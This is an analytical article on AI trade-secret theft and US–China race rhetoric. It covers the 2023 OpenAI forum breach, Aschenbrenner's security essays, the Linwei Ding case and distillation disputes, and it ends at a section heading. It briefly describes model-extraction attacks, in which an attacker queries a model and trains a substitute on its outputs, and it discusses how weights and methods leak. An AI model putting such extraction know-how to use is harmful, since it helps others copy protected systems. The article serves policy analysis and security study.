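# AI trade-secret theft, lab breaches and distillation claims, and their effect on talk of a US–China AI race

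## What can be taken from an AI company, and how AI came to be called a race

A handful of companies, known in the field as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Since 2023 American AI companies have dealt with thefts by insiders, break-ins, and what some of them describe as large-scale copying of their models by Chinese competitors. Officials, executives and commentators in the United States have cited these incidents to argue that the country is in a race with China to build advanced AI, and that its labs need much tighter security if it is to keep its lead. The lead here means how far ahead in time the best American models are of the best Chinese ones.

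A real incident can still be poor evidence for either claim. An engineer may steal files to start his own company, with no government involved, and two countries could race for years without anyone stealing anything. How much an incident proves depends first on what was taken.

### Four things an outsider can obtain

Security specialists worry most about model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in a very large file, and whoever has the file can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect weights. It singled them out because they embody everything expensive about a model, namely the data, the methods and the computing power. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the file avoids those costs, along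 with the provider's restrictions and monitoring. The thief would still need the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The thief would also need chips to run the model, which RAND treated as a small obstacle, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that the running cost could be larger. It considers a case in which the computing power spent on training stays near the GPT-4 level while the amount spent on answering users grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold each year, and would still have to pay far more than that to run the model at commercial scale. This is a strong assumption, but even without it, the two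 estimates apply to different thieves. A small group that wants an unrestricted model for a cyberattack needs few chips, as does an intelligence agency with a few narrow uses in mind. A company that wants to serve millions of customers needs data centres, and talk of a race is mostly about this kind of company.

RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

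A stolen file also captures a model at only one point in time. It reveals some of the methods behind that model, but a lab that wants to build the next one needs algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished ways to train or run models more efficiently or with better results. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that average rate, a developer who obtained a year's worth of new methods could match an earlier result with about a third of the computing power. The average covers the whole field, including published work, so it doesn't measure the value of any single lab's secrets.

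Methods are harder to guard than weights because they are small. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an engineer can pass one on in conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated such human routes as highly feasible for every class of adversary, from the weakest to the strongest. Someone who takes a method still lacks the rest of the recipe, the data and the computing power. Methods that save computing power are worth most to developers who are short of it. They come up often in arguments about Chinese labs because American export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips to China.

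Designs for chips and data centres are engineering documents that set out how a processor works, how to join thousands of processors into one machine, and how to divide the work among them. Someone who steals them gains years of design effort, and some of it, especially the networking and scheduling software, may be useful with other hardware. But even with a first-rate chip design, a thief would need a plant capable of making the most sophisticated chips to agree to manufacture it, or the machines to build such a plant. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the President until 2021, acknowledged that the United States also had a manufacturing problem. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the country no longer manufactured the world's most sophisticated chips, and that a single plant, 110 miles across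 the water from China, produced the vast majority of them.

A model's answers are the only asset here that the company sells. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Developers do it openly with their own systems to get a smaller version that is cheaper to run. An outsider can do it through a paying account. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) describes the basic procedure under the heading of model theft. The attacker sends the target many inputs, records the responses, and trains a substitute on the pairs. The paper's example is an image classifier, but the same principle applies to chatbots, and the attacker never needs access to the original model's internals.

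*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of attacks that copy models, gives two reasons for copying a model when access to it is already for sale. The copy can be used without the provider's fees or daily caps, and an attacker can study its internals to plan an attack on the original. The motive that American companies attribute to Chinese ones, catching up with a competitor, is close to the first reason.

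The distiller gets a model that behaves like the original on the kinds of questions the original was asked. The distiller does not get the original's weights, training data or methods, and has to supply a model to train and the chips to train it on. How closely the copy matches the original has to be measured, and the 2025 dispute over the Chinese company DeepSeek was the first large public argument about this. The US government calls distillation that is covert and violates the provider's terms "adversarial distillation".

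### Trade-secret theft and economic espionage

Newspapers use "theft" and "espionage" for all of this, but American law is narrower. Congress created two offences in 1996, and the U.S. Code now defines them as follows.

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| What the person takes | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it | Any trade secret |
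| What the person does | Knowingly steals it, copies or sends it without authorisation, or receives it knowing of the theft; attempt and conspiracy also count | The same |
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent, in any way |
| Required state of mind | Intent to convert the secret to that benefit, and intent or knowledge that the offence will injure an owner | Intent or knowledge that the offence will benefit the foreign party |
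| Longest prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

The offences in the table do not depend on the thief's nationality or the country where the files end up. A person who takes secrets to a private firm in China commits the lesser offence unless prosecutors can also prove a link to a government. Economic espionage also depends on what the defendant intended or knew, so a jury can convict without evidence that a foreign government received anything, and a conviction does not by itself establish that China gained anything. Both points came up in the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

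Both offences also require a trade secret. Section 1839 of the same chapter defines one as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Weights in a locked system easily fit that definition, as do unpublished methods and chip designs that the company has guarded.

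A model's answers to customers are hard to treat as trade secrets. Providers commonly forbid customers to train competing models on these answers, but terms of use are a contract, and breach of contract is not an element of either crime. A breach gives the provider grounds to close the customer's account or sue. A prosecutor would have to show that text the company sold to anyone who asked contained a secret. That may not be impossible. If a distiller used false identities to extract something the company does hide, such as a model's internal reasoning, the prosecutor could cite the words "by fraud, artifice, or deception", which appear in the definitions of both crimes. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the hidden material was a trade secret and that the distiller had the required state of mind.

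Other laws may cover the same conduct. The Congressional Research Service (2012) noted that acts that violate the 1996 statute can also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which lets victims sue in some circumstances. So it would be wrong to call covert distillation lawful, or to call it espionage based only on a provider's complaint.

### Race framing before 2023

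Race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win, is older than any of these incidents. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, a line that was widely quoted. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, reported that this view had become commonplace in the world's capitals, but argued that the "arms race" story was mistaken and created dangers of its own. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) had already criticised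 mainstream media for presenting AI as a contest between two countries, arguing that the technology was too general for that and that many states would compete.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) is the best-known academic version of the objection. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote it in November 2017, within months of the Chinese plan, and observed that people were increasingly using the rhetoric of a race for strategic advantage, sometimes about weapons and sometimes about AI in general. They warned that an actual race could push developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. They also warned that the story of a race could do harm whether or not it was accurate, and they looked for other ways to frame the rush to build AI that would encourage cooperation. They acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, with companies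 competing for a small pool of researchers and states announcing large ambitions.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a harder line. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He was criticizing a narrower claim than in 2018, since China has published its aim to lead in AI, but that is not the same as racing to superintelligence. The 2026 paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

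The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for language that presented AI as a competition. CSET's *Mainframes* reports that the number of such articles grew over the period, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. Most of them used the frame to explain the state of the world. Americans who used it to urge a change of course most often came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The count is a rough measure of talk about a US–China race, because it includes rivalry between companies and between any two countries, and two of the three outlets are American publications on defence and foreign policy. It does show that competitive language about AI did not begin with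 a theft.

By 2021 the framing had official standing. The NSCAI had fifteen members from industry, universities and national security. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Work had earlier warned of another "Sputnik moment", according to The Week's *US at risk of losing AI arms race to China and Russia*. In their introduction to the final report, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. The report's strategy chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, recommended that the government "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it".

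The commission also linked the race to theft. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* describes a Chinese campaign of "licit and illicit technology transfer", ranks China as the most significant threat of this kind, and puts the cost to the United States at $300 billion to $600 billion a year. Its source for that range is a February 2020 newspaper report quoting William Evanina, then a senior American counterintelligence official. The range, however, covers all technology, with no separate figure for AI, and includes not only spying but also evasion of export controls and commercial deals that gave access to intellectual property.

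In that chapter, the commission called for controls on chipmaking equipment coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan, closer screening of investments and visas, and better protection for university research. These differ from the remedies that later became familiar, and security inside AI companies is not among the headline recommendations. The commission also warned that too much protection could stifle innovation. It opposed cutting most research ties with China, on the ground that 85 to 90 per cent of Chinese doctoral students at American universities stayed in the United States after graduating.

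In 2021 an official American body had already said that China was a near-equal in AI, that it was stealing technology on a vast scale, and that the United States had to win. Someone who says the same after a break-in at a lab may have learned something from it, or may be using it as a new example for an argument that was already being made. Four checks, applied to each case, help to tell which.

1. Did people cite the incident by name? A reference to "Chinese theft" in general could rest on anything in the commission's account.
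2. Did the wording or the policy change after the incident? A change is only weak evidence of influence, since other things happened in the same months, but if nothing changed the incident can hardly have mattered much.
3. Had the same people, or the institutions they speak for, made the same claim before? If they had, the incident at most added force to it.
4. Did the proven facts support the use that people made of them? Proof that an employee stole files does not show that a government sent him, and proof that a company distilled a model does not show that anyone took the weights.

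## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times first made the breach public on 4 July 2024. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the full article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

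Although the story mentions no Chinese suspect, the breach became part of the argument about China, largely because of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who had warned OpenAI's board about Chinese espionage.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

Most of the story, including what the hacker took and how far the hacker got, comes from two people familiar with the incident, who spoke to the Times anonymously because the information was sensitive. They said that executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and informed the board, but decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security. The company did not inform the FBI or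 any other law enforcement agency.

OpenAI has confirmed much less on the record. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company had addressed the incident and shared it with the board. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes a separate statement in which OpenAI said that it had also told employees and had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". Neither statement covers who the hacker was, what they took, or why the company kept quiet.

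Many outlets repeated the story but added little evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) attributed the details to the Times. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer quoted in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, pointed out that OpenAI had not confirmed the details, though he thought the incident had probably happened. ITPro also wrote, without naming a source, that the breach was not believed to have exposed any algorithms, a claim that goes further than the Times report.

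The hacker could not reach the model weights, so anything taken of lasting value would have been algorithmic secrets. Nobody has said publicly whether the forum posts about new models contained usable training methods or only office talk. The hacker's identity is also uncertain, because the public has only two anonymous people's account of what executives believed. The FBI was not informed, and there is no sign that any outside investigator checked the account, though the lack of a check is not evidence that the hacker worked for China.

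### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to the Times, after the breach he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Some retellings, such as *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024), went further and said the breach led him to send it. OpenAI fired him in April 2024.

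The dates don't fit that version well. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that he wrote the memo and showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers a few weeks before a "major security incident". He said he sent it to a couple of board members after the incident. But Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with the forum breach, and told the board about it, before Aschenbrenner joined the company.

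Another of his remarks supports OpenAI's chronology. He told Patel that when he was fired he was just short of his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest. Cliffs usually fall a year after hiring, so he probably started around April 2023, when OpenAI was telling its staff about a breach that had already happened, or later. Either a different incident alarmed him or someone has the order of events wrong. A footnote to the transcript says only that an item previously linked there was not the incident he meant.

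The reason for the firing is also in dispute. Woo and Palazzolo cited one person with knowledge of the situation in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* summarizes their report and places the firings after an internal power struggle. The ally in the headline was Aschenbrenner. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had taken part in a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

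Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do anything a human brain can. After removing a reference to a future computing cluster, he sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he says was normal at the company. He says that when he pressed OpenAI on what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. Morris instead cites an allegation, reported by The Information, that Aschenbrenner leaked to journalists.

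He also says the human resources department formally warned him for sending the security memo to the board, and that someone there called his worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party racist and unconstructive. He says OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, took his side and called both labels absurd. Bourgeois told the Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment when Transformer published *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* in June 2024.

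Both sides have an interest in their version being believed, but they disagree less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner accepts that leaking was the main charge against him, and Bourgeois's statement does not address the earlier warning. If Aschenbrenner is right on every point, OpenAI treated an internal critic badly and did not want to hear concerns about its security, but his account would not show that anyone in China stole anything from the company.

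### From a private hacker to China

The Times linked the breach to China by reporting that some employees feared foreign adversaries such as China could steal the technology too. It called such fears "not unreasonable" and cited testimony that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had given to Congress a month earlier about Chinese hackers who used Microsoft's systems to attack federal networks. The Honolulu reprint named China in its headline, while The Star in Malaysia ran the same report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

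GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* explained the employees' reasoning that if a private individual could get in, so could a country like China. This is a sound argument about vulnerability, because an intelligence service has more money and skill than almost any individual. It doesn't show whether China had tried, and it applies only to the forum, since this hacker never reached the models.

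Kolochenko told ITPro that state-backed groups were "aggressively targeting" AI companies because the global AI race had become a matter of national security. He may have been right, but he gave no example of such an attack.

The Times report also gave reasons to worry less about theft. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said that the theft of its latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. These judgements were about the models of mid-2024 and do not apply to later ones. The Times also reported that Chinese companies were building systems nearly as powerful as the best American ones, and a competitor that close has less to gain from theft.

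### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

On 4 June 2024, a month before the Times report, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that predicted AGI by about 2027. One of the essays, *Lock Down the Labs*, argues that American labs hold secrets worth a years-long lead, that they cannot protect those secrets from a determined state, and that the government therefore has to step in. The essay does not mention the OpenAI breach. Its example of theft from an AI company is the case of Linwei Ding, who was indicted in the United States and who, according to prosecutors, copied Google files into Apple Notes and exported them as PDFs.

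#### What the secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner was not very worried about the theft of 2024's model weights. He thought GPT-4's would do little for China without the methods used to produce them, though weights would become critical once models could do AI research themselves. He considered the theft of methods more urgent, because he estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, or roughly tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. He thought well-kept secrets were worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. By his rough guess, American export controls on chips raised computing costs for Chinese labs about threefold, so a single year of leaked methods would cancel out the controls. He also expected developers to run short of internet text to train on, a limit he called the data wall, and thought labs that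 found a way past it and kept it secret would leave everyone else stuck.

RAND's later estimate, which works out to about 2.8-fold a year, supports the threefold rate. But both are averages for the whole field, and a thief gains only from methods it doesn't already know and wouldn't soon discover. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a Chinese lab six months behind on methods would gain less than a factor of two. It would have to be two to four years behind to gain a factor of 10 to 100.

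He expected a gap of about that size because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. Patel doubted it. He said that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and that the Soviet Union could have built a better first atomic bomb if it had not copied the American one. He also questioned what a spy would steal, since Chinese researchers could probably think of a simple key idea themselves, and copying files would not transfer the intuition of a few brilliant people.

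Aschenbrenner answered that a new method consists of a basic idea, many details that matter, and the engineering needed for a very large training run. He thought China would manage the engineering. When Patel asked why it would not then manage the rest, Aschenbrenner said he didn't know, and gave an example from the Second World War. The physicist Enrico Fermi, under pressure from colleagues, had withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists, who had mismeasured graphite, chose heavy water and fell behind. The story is a good example of secrecy working once, but it doesn't show how often a competitor makes that kind of mistake.

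When pressed on the length of the lead, Aschenbrenner said that even six months would make a huge difference, because AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research. His argument that a short lead matters therefore depends on his forecast. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If AGI arrived later, the secrets would still have value, but labs would have more time to protect them and the case for emergency measures would be weaker.

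#### Whether labs can keep them

Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that employees talked about them at parties. He thought Google DeepMind probably had the best security of any lab, yet it had placed itself at level 0 on a scale, roughly based on RAND's security levels, where level 4 offers some chance against the most capable states. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said his "own assumption" was that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. This is not evidence that it was happening. Aschenbrenner also listed feats of state hackers, such as getting into a nuclear programme with no connection to outside networks. These are good evidence of what states can do, but they are little evidence of what states had done to AI labs.

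The forum breach would have been better evidence for him than much of this, because it happened at one of the companies he was describing. It is mixed evidence, though, since the hacker read the forum and got no further. OpenAI rejects his description of its security. Its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT, a claim that outsiders could not check either.

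If American labs leaked as freely as Aschenbrenner said, it is hard to see how the United States could have been years ahead. He answered that China's leaders had not yet understood how important AGI would be, so they had not made their greatest effort, and that the most valuable methods were only then being invented. He predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. This is hard to check because a Chinese lab with a similar method may have stolen it, developed it independently, or read about it in a paper.

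He was more hopeful about defending against ordinary industrial espionage. Some quantitative trading firms keep their edge for years, even though an employee could give away their secrets in an hour's conversation, and he thought AI labs could match that security on their own. He thought only the full effort of a state like China would be too much for a private company.

#### Whether the government must step in

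Aschenbrenner relied on an unnamed security expert, who estimated that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI system if it made this its top priority. Getting the probability down to single digits would more or less require a government project. The measures Aschenbrenner had in mind included data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, security clearances, secure rooms for all researchers, and constant testing by the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body.

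He told Patel that this would be a partnership led by companies, like Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reads it as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history.

This is the weakest of the three steps. It rests on one anonymous estimate about a system that did not yet exist. The government's security record is poor, as Aschenbrenner partly conceded, and his list of successful attacks included the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. A government also does not have to run a project to protect it. Officials could vet staff, share intelligence and test defences while the companies stayed independent.

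In reply to the complaint that all this would slow American labs down, he wrote that it was better to keep 90 per cent of the speed as a national advantage than to lose the whole advantage to theft. But the comparison assumes that the measures would work completely and that everything would leak without them. The slowdown could also exceed 10 per cent, because strict clearances would probably exclude many foreign researchers. Policy researchers cited in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprint said that barring foreign talent from American projects could significantly impede progress.

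#### The objection that the argument feeds a race

Other critics were more concerned with the contest Aschenbrenner described than with security. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, argued that Aschenbrenner's essays made a dangerous struggle between nations more likely, though he claimed only to describe one. Patel asked why the United States should not start by seeking cooperation with China. Aschenbrenner replied that no agreement would be stable while either side could win by getting three months ahead. He wanted the United States and its allies to build a clear lead first and then offer China a deal, with shared benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence against it.

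Patel wondered whether a China that saw itself losing might invade Taiwan or blow up an American data centre. Aschenbrenner said that the United States would probably have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, which he called a terrible option. So by his own account, the plan for avoiding a reckless race includes a very dangerous period, which supports Deogin's worry. But this doesn't show that the labs are secure, and a person could favour most of Aschenbrenner's security measures while rejecting the race framing.

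Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that policymakers and national security officials, the intended readers of Aschenbrenner's essays, passed them around. A longtime specialist in AI governance told her that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the labs and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, admired the essays but feared that people who wanted to speed up AI at all costs to beat China would use them, whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed.

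Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. He launched a hedge fund alongside the essays, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, with bets on chip, infrastructure and power companies. A friend told Goldman that he was backing his stated views with his money. The fund gives him a reason to promote rapid AI growth, though its connection to his argument that labs should guard their secrets is less obvious.

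### The four checks applied to the breach

People began citing the breach by name in warnings about China only in July 2024, after Aschenbrenner had published his argument. He had mentioned a security incident to Patel, and the Times took this to be the forum breach, but the dates make that doubtful.

There is little evidence that the breach changed policy. OpenAI says that it fixed the underlying problem. In 2024 it created a Safety and Security Committee and appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board. Both steps came more than a year after the breach and before the public knew about it, and the coverage does not link them to the breach. The coverage also does not mention any law or government order that resulted from it.

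Aschenbrenner says he wrote his memo before the incident that alarmed him, and the NSCAI had already warned of Chinese theft in 2021.

The breach showed that an outsider could read OpenAI employees' discussions of their newest work, and that the company needed to protect those discussions better. It does not support a claim that China had taken anything from OpenAI, and the only account of the hacker points to a private individual.

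## The Linwei Ding case, from indictment to sentence

The one AI-company theft that Aschenbrenner did cite is much better documented than the OpenAI breach. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and Google software engineer, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a private account while he looked for work in China and then founded a company there. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, or knew that he would, when he took the files. The theft convictions stand, and the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison. Both Ding and the Justice Department are appealing.

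### Two Chinese companies and a private account

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to NDTV Profit. Google hired him in 2019. He worked on software that helps the company's data centres efficiently run graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models. The job gave him access to the designs he later took.

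The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest account of the theft, from the prosecution's side. Ding uploaded files on and off from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded those to his own Google Cloud account. A Google security manager later told the jury that the cutting and pasting removed information identifying Google as the author, according to the trial summaries in Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

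In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. Rongshu was a young company that planned to make software to speed up AI work on GPUs. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the five months from late October 2022 in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu without telling Google.

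By the end of May 2023, Ding had his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and had applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and coaches start-ups. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that divides work among the thousands of chips in an AI data centre. Google already had such a system, which prosecutors called the "brain" of its supercomputing centres.

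That November, Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital, and pitched the company to investors in Beijing. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) calls the pitch the most important presentation of his life. A few days later, he circulated a Zhisuan document which said that the team had experience with Google's platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

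On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files, this time from China and to a second private account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads or either Chinese company. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

Google did not learn of the Beijing pitch until 29 December, when it searched Ding's network history and found the older uploads. Its cameras had also recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

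### What he took, and how much

The charges covered seven categories of documents. Three concerned Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that the company designs itself: the inner workings of the chip, the machines built around it, and the software that runs them. Two concerned Google's GPU machines and their software, and two concerned the SmartNIC, a Google-designed network card that moves data quickly between machines. None of the seven categories included model weights, and the charges did not describe methods for training a particular model.

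The software designs were closest to Ding's own plans, since Zhisuan proposed to sell that kind of software. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Published figures for the size of the theft differ, mostly because they count different things. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), which draws on the 2024 indictment, gives more than 500 files. The superseding indictment raised that to more than 1,000. The government's final count was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors claimed only 105 of those documents contained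 trade secrets.

After the verdict, the Justice Department referred to more than 2,000 pages "containing Google's AI trade secrets". This is probably the total length of the 105 documents, which would average about 20 pages each, though the department did not say so. Infobae misreported the 105 documents as 105 pages, which makes the theft look much smaller than the one the jury considered.

### Prosecutors add a foreign government

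A grand jury first indicted Ding in March 2024, only for theft of trade secrets. A year earlier, the Justice and Commerce departments had set up a Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop sensitive technology from reaching hostile states (Adams and Brown, 2026, *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*). So officials were already looking for cases involving foreign governments, although the original charges against Ding did not depend on a foreign government's involvement.

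The superseding indictment of 4 February 2025 supplied the government. It paired each theft count with an espionage count for the same documents and the same dates, and added a section under the heading "DING Intended to Benefit the PRC Government and Instrumentalities" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). Prosecutors relied there on four documents:

- a slide presentation of November 2023 that cited the Chinese State Council's 2017 AI plan;
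- the same presentation's reference to official rules that encourage home-grown chips and software;
- an application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which Ding wrote that his product would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level";
- a Zhisuan memo of 14 December 2023 about selling services to government agencies and universities.

The first two items come from the same presentation, so there are three documents, all from November and December 2023. The thefts Ding was charged with had ended in April 2023.

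Ding asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed anything. At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if another country had been involved (Eslinger, 2025, *Ex-Google Engineer Unlikely To Beat AI Trade Secrets Charges*). He still let it proceed, ruling that the espionage law requires neither foreign sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit to a foreign government can be strategic or reputational as well as economic.

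The judge thought the memo about selling to public bodies was enough to take the charge to trial. He was much less convinced that Ding meant to advance China's national AI goals, and wrote that the idea of Ding wanting to benefit the Chinese state, and not just himself, "seems dubious". Prosecutors therefore knew of his doubts well before the trial.

### The trial and the verdict

The trial opened on 12 January 2026. Prosecutors called an MIT computer scientist to show that the documents were valuable. They told the jury that Ding could use the files to "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, work that had taken Google more than ten years. In closing arguments, prosecutor Molly Priedeman tied the theft to Ding's business plans, saying that he uploaded more Google documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage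 Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026).

Other evidence concerned Ding's honesty. An FBI agent testified that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had listed as a reference. Ding had also told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

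The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable care to protect them. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, some carried no confidentiality notice, and patents had already made some of the information public. The indictment had described access as limited to staff whose jobs required it. A defence expert added that nobody could rebuild Google's technology from the files and that they were of little value to competitors.

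Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, also said that prosecutors were asking the jury to speculate about his client's plans. He said Ding had not used the documents, passed them on or looked for a buyer. The trial coverage describes no handover of the files to a Chinese company or agency. Whether Ding used or shared the files matters a great deal for working out what China gained, but less under the criminal law, which depends on intent.

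On 29 January, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, said that Ding had put American technological leadership at risk while pursuing ventures aligned with the Chinese government. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI placed the case in a "high-stakes race to dominate the field of artificial intelligence" and said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

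The verdict did not establish that last claim, because Chhabria had already ruled that a conviction did not require any official in China to have asked Ding for anything. Rozhavsky's wording suggests an agent acting for a state. Five years earlier, the NSCAI had described the competition in terms similar to his talk of a race.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

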